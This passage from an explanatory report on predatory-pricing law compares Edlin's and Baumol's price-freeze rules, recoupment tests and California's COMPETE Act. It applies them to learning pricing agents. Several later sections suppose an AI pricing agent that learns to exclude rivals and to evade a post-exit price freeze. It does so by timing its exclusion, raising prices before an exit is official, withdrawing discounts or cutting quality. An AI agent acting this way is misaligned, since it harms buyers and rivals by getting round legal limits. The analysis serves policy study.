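If the independent sued under California law, neither the chain nor its supplier could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. But the statute preserves other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The chain could still argue that the independent would have closed anyway, or that the supplier was mostly to blame.

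The statute also removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. If a claim requires a purpose to harm competitors, the chain could argue that nobody had such a purpose, and that this is different from blaming the agent's autonomy. The statute's text leaves open whether a court should accept that distinction. Because the Sherman Act is a federal law, California cannot change what a plaintiff must prove under it.

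## Rules that do not depend on intent or recoupment

Since the 1970s, economists have proposed limits on what a dominant firm may do when a rival enters or leaves. To enforce such limits, an authority would need records of prices, entry and exit, but it would not need to establish why an agent cut its price or prove recoupment. The limits can also cover price cuts that exclude rivals while staying above cost, which American and European price-cost tests generally permit.

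### Limits on the response to a new rival

In 1977 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed barring a dominant firm from raising its output for 12 to 18 months after a rival enters. Edlin, in *Stopping Above-Cost Predatory Pricing* (2002), proposes a stricter version. If a newcomer charged at least 20 per cent less than a monopolist, the monopolist could not respond with substantial price cuts or significant product improvements for 12 to 18 months. It would be liable for doing so even if its price covered its costs. Edlin accepts that the threshold and the length of the restriction could vary by industry.

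In the earlier example, a monopolist with a unit cost of $2 charges $10 and faces a newcomer with a unit cost of $5. At present, the monopolist can wait for the newcomer to enter and then charge $4.99. Under Edlin's rule, the newcomer could enter at $8 or less, and the monopolist would have to stay at about $10. To keep the newcomer out, the monopolist would have to charge no more than $6.25 from the start, because 20 per cent off $6.25 is $5, the newcomer's cost. Buyers therefore gain whether or not the newcomer enters.

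Edlin applies the rule to the American Airlines case. When Vanguard began flying between Kansas City and Dallas in January 1995, American's average one-way fare was $107 to $117. By April it was $80 or lower, and American later added flights. Vanguard had ended its nonstop flights by December, and American's average fare then rose to between $108 and $147 during the first nine months of 1996. The district court found nothing unlawful because American had covered its variable cost. Edlin's rule would have required American, if it had a monopoly, to keep its fares and timetable largely unchanged until at least early 1996.

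Edlin's rule can also protect a newcomer whose costs are higher than the monopolist's. Buyers may still gain from its presence, but society spends more to produce the same flights. In markets that newcomers would enter even without the rule, buyers may lose too, because the freeze delays the price competition that normally follows entry.

### Limits on raising prices after an exit

William Baumol proposed a different rule in 1979. An incumbent could cut its price by any amount when a rival appeared, but if the rival left, the incumbent would have to keep the low price more or less permanently. The rule reduces recoupment directly, and buyers keep the benefit of the price war.

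Edlin objects that American law prohibits excluding rivals, not charging high prices, and that raising prices after a rival exits invites new competitors. Baumol's rule also gives a monopolist no reason to charge less before anyone enters. In the $10 example, $4.99 is the monopolist's most profitable price once the newcomer enters, so the monopolist would charge it even if it had to keep that price. The newcomer would expect this and stay out, and buyers would go on paying $10.

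In 2019, Edlin and other researchers tested the rules in laboratory experiments, which Rey and colleagues summarise. Over four periods, incumbents faced entrants with higher costs. A ban on below-cost pricing had little effect, while both Edlin's and Baumol's rules encouraged entry. Buyers did best under Edlin's rule, which led incumbents to charge less before entry, and did almost as well under Baumol's. But overall welfare was lowest under Edlin's rule.

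Elhauge, a leading critic of limits on above-cost price cuts, argues that such limits are hard to implement and that Baumol's rule distorts incentives. An implementation problem would arise if the wholesale price of petrol rose by 20 cents a litre after the independent closed. A chain that had to stay at €1.60 would lose money on every litre, so the limit would have to move with wholesale prices. The authority would again have to measure costs, though an industry price index might be enough.

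### The two rules in a market with repeated entry

Rey and colleagues add both rules to the model described earlier, in which an incumbent faces one possible rival at a time. With the same figures as before, the incumbent earns 10 a month alone, 6 when it shares the market and −1 when it preys on a rival, and the monthly discount factor is 0.9. An entrant pays 5 to enter and earns 2 a month in a shared market.

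Freezing the incumbent's response to entry changes the entrant's decision but not the incumbent's incentive to prey. Without any rule, the entrant stays out if it expects predation after a month. If the law freezes the incumbent's behaviour for two further months, the entrant can expect 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, which covers its entry cost. After the freeze, the outcome depends on how soon another rival would appear. If the monthly chance of a new rival is 0.5, predation is unprofitable and the firms share the market permanently. If it is 0.2, the incumbent drives the entrant out and later does the same to the next one.

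Baumol's rule changes the incumbent's incentive instead. It prolongs the period of low profit and delays the monopoly. If the freeze lasts T months after the exit, predation pays only up to a lower ratio of sacrifice to monthly gain:

new limit = old limit × δᵀ(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δᵀ⁺¹)

Here δ is the discount factor. The table applies this to the same incumbent, with a 0.2 monthly chance of a new entrant.

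| Months of frozen price after exit | Profit given up | Gain if rivals keep entering | Gain if rivals stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 24.1 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 28.7 | 6.7 | 23.6 |

One month is enough to make predation unprofitable if new rivals keep arriving, but four months are needed if the threat of predation would keep them all away.

### When a full ban would hurt buyers

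A long enough freeze of either kind has the same effect as a ban on predation. Where rivals keep entering and leaving, Rey and colleagues find that a ban does harm if:

(1 − chance of entry) × monopoly welfare + chance of entry × (predation welfare − entry cost) > shared-market welfare

The entry cost counts only to the extent that the authority cares about it. Leaving out entry costs, a ban in the earlier market where the incumbent could open a second plant would hurt buyers only if the chance of a new entrant was between about 0.48 and 0.57. Above that range, the incumbent would not prey even without a ban, because its monopoly would be too short. The case against a ban is therefore sound in theory, but in this market it applies only within that narrow range.

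Combining the two freezes can do better than a ban. Rey and colleagues would set the longest freeze after exit that still leaves predation profitable, so that buyers get longer periods of low prices. They would add a freeze after entry only where newcomers could not otherwise recover their entry cost. In the same market, suppose one period's profit covers the entry cost and the chance of a new entrant is 0.25 a month.

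| Months of frozen price after exit | What the incumbent does | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preys on each entrant | 2,215 |
| 1 | Preys on each entrant | 2,598 |
| 2 | Preys on each entrant | 2,871 |
| 3 or more | Shares the market | 2,812 |

A two-month freeze is best, but it is only 2 per cent better than a ban, and predation is still barely profitable under it. An authority unsure of the figures should choose a longer freeze, because a freeze that is one month too short costs buyers 273, compared with 59 for one that is a month too long.

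### How an agent would respond to a freeze

A freeze affects what an agent learns only if it changes the prices the agent can set or the profit it receives. A fine imposed three years later would change neither unless the programmer included it in the reward. Either freeze is much easier to write into the software than a ban on predatory plans. No one seems to have trained agents under either rule, but the earlier examples suggest how they might respond.

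Under a price freeze, the petrol chain would have to stay at €1.60 after a hundred-day price war. If it then sold 2,000 litres a day with average variable cost still at €1.50, it would break even, earning €200 a day less than when it shared the road with a rival. If the daily discount factor were 0.999 and the price war led to a permanent monopoly, a one-year freeze would cut the net value of the price war from about €288,000 to €136,000. The freeze would have to last about 865 days to make the price war unprofitable.

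A shorter freeze could still make predation harder to discover. Q-learning carries a later gain back by one step per completed price war. An agent that treated each day as a separate situation would therefore need at least 465 closures to learn the plan under a one-year freeze, compared with 100 without a freeze.

The four-round market in *Algorithmic Predation* shows how an agent might work around Baumol's rule. In the table, the rivals charge the same prices as in the test with exit barred: 0.85, 0.84 and then 0.80 for as long as they remain.

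| Firm X's prices | Rivals | X's profit, no rule | X's profit, price frozen after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.55, then the best price allowed | Leave after round 2 | 0.867 | 0.128 |
| 0.51, 0.64, 0.73, then the best price allowed | Leave after round 3 | 0.632 | 0.451 |
| 0.51, 0.64, 0.79, 0.94 | Stay | 0.419 | 0.419 |

The rule changes X's best strategy from excluding its rivals early to waiting until they are so weak that a price of 0.73 will drive them out, because X can then keep charging 0.73. The rivals still leave, but X's final price is 0.73 instead of 1.16. X's remaining gain from excluding them depends on the study's generous assumption about what happens to their customers after they leave.

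An agent could also raise its price before the exit is official. If the independent gave notice on its lease on day 90, the agent might return to €2.00 on day 95, and the authority would then freeze the price at the monopoly level. The authority could prevent this by basing the limit on the chain's average price over the months before the exit. An average would also keep the chain from being held to €1.40 just because its agent was exploring when the independent closed.

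Baumol's rule applies only if the rival exits, so the agent might also avoid it by weakening its rival without driving it out. It could then recoup its losses by pressuring the rival to raise its prices, as Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of trying to do.

Freezing only the list price leaves another loophole when a seller sets personal prices. The seller in the earlier example charged 800 loyal buyers 12 and offered 200 contested buyers a price of 7. If the authority froze every buyer's price, the seller would earn 1,000 a month after the exit, less than the 1,600 it earned by sharing the market. If the authority froze only the list price of 12, the seller could withdraw the discounts and earn 2,000 a month. That is 400 a month more than it earned by sharing the market, so it would recover its 3,600 sacrifice in nine months without raising the list price.

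An agent that controls more than the price could cut quality instead. A petrol station could shorten its opening hours, and an online shop could slow deliveries or make returns harder. Baumol's rule also bars the incumbent from restricting output, but service is harder for an authority to measure than output.

### Which exclusion Edlin's rule would miss

Edlin's rule would restore the time that newcomers lose to fast repricing software. But an agent with a high discount factor could wait for the freeze to end. It might also learn to charge less before anyone enters, as Edlin intends, though only if its data showed that high prices attract rivals.

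The rule would not protect the independent on the empty road, which is already in business, or apply to any of the exclusions in *Algorithmic Predation*, where all three firms are present from the start. Even a new petrol station would struggle to qualify. If the chain charged €1.90, the new station would have to charge €1.52, and it would lose money at that price if its costs were the same as the chain's. In a market with such thin margins, the threshold would have to be much lower than 20 per cent.

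### Proposals to change the American test

Other reformers would keep a case-by-case test but no longer require plaintiffs to prove recoupment. In 2020 the House Judiciary Committee recommended that Congress make this change by overriding *Brooke Group* and related decisions, but Congress has not done so. Rey and colleagues think the recommendation goes too far, because their model gives more support to a recoupment test than to a test that compares price with cost.

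Leslie argued in 2013 that courts could drop the recoupment requirement and still screen out weak claims, because plaintiffs would have to prove monopoly power, a below-cost price, predatory intent and an injury caused by the loss of competition. Defendants could also offer a business justification. If a learning agent set the price, the intent requirement would again force plaintiffs to prove a purpose that nobody had. Kirkwood's version avoids this problem by relying on the below-cost price and the lack of a justification.

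Regulators have also tried to restrict pricing that excludes rivals while staying above cost. In 1998 the US Department of Transportation proposed treating an airline's response to a newcomer as unfair competition if it fell far short of maximising the airline's profit, even if the airline made no loss. Edlin points out that this rule would not cover a price cut that excluded the newcomer and was also the airline's most profitable choice.

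### California's new law

In 2026, California came close to dropping the requirements that a plaintiff show a price below the cost measures used in federal law and likely recoupment. The legislature had asked the California Law Revision Commission in 2022 to study monopolies by single firms, and the commission's *Antitrust Law* (2026) led to Assembly Bill 1776, known as the COMPETE Act. Under the commission's draft, courts would not impose either requirement. The law firm Pillsbury warned that dynamic pricing systems often produce aggressive short-term prices for ordinary reasons, such as clearing stock or automatically matching a competitor. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The COMPETE Act* (2026) argued that the bill could lead courts to condemn lawful competition.

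Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much narrower version on 30 September 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* (2026), only the state's attorney general and district attorneys can sue under the new provisions, and they must prove "substantial market power". The independent petrol station therefore could not sue under them. Hovenkamp (2026), in *What is in California's "Compete Act"?*, describes the law as a state equivalent of section 2 of the Sherman Act that does far less than the original proposal. Economic Liberties' *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* criticises it for falling short of that proposal.

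It is unclear whether prosecutors will have to prove below-cost pricing and recoupment. Under the Act, federal decisions are "at most instructive", and Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines "Monopolization"* (2026) lists predatory pricing among the areas where state law may diverge. A prosecutor must begin by showing either an anticompetitive purpose or an immediate anticompetitive effect. The second could cover an agent whose strategy nobody chose. However, a price war immediately lowers what buyers pay, so a prosecutor who acted before the rival closed might still need to prove an anticompetitive purpose.

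If the prosecutor gets past this stage, the firm can offer a justification, such as testing demand. The prosecutor can still win by proving that the firm could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way. For an exploring agent, a less restrictive way might be to test only prices above average variable cost.

### The options compared

The table compares the American test with the main alternatives.

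| Option | What the plaintiff or authority must prove | Does it reach above-cost exclusion? | Risk of punishing real competition | What an authority must observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US test | Below-cost price and likely recoupment, plus monopoly power or a likely monopoly under section 2 | No | Low | Prices, costs and barriers to entry |
| Kirkwood's test | Below-cost price with no justification | No | Moderate, because sellers must defend promotions and price experiments | Prices, costs and the reasons for a price |
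| Claims based on profit sacrifice | A sacrifice that only the rival's exit could repay | Yes | High, because a court must estimate a price nobody charged | Costs, demand and rivals' likely responses |
| Edlin's rule | Monopoly power, a newcomer's large discount and a prohibited response | Yes, for new rivals only | High during the freeze, which also blocks efficient price cuts | Entry, prices and product improvements |
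| Baumol's rule | Dominance, a rival's exit and a later price rise | Partly, because a firm can still exclude if it keeps its price low | Moderate, because a firm may avoid price cuts it cannot reverse | Exit, prices, output, quality and changes in industry costs |
| California's Act | Substantial market power and an anticompetitive purpose or effect | Unsettled | Depends on how far courts follow federal law | Market power, effects and less restrictive alternatives |
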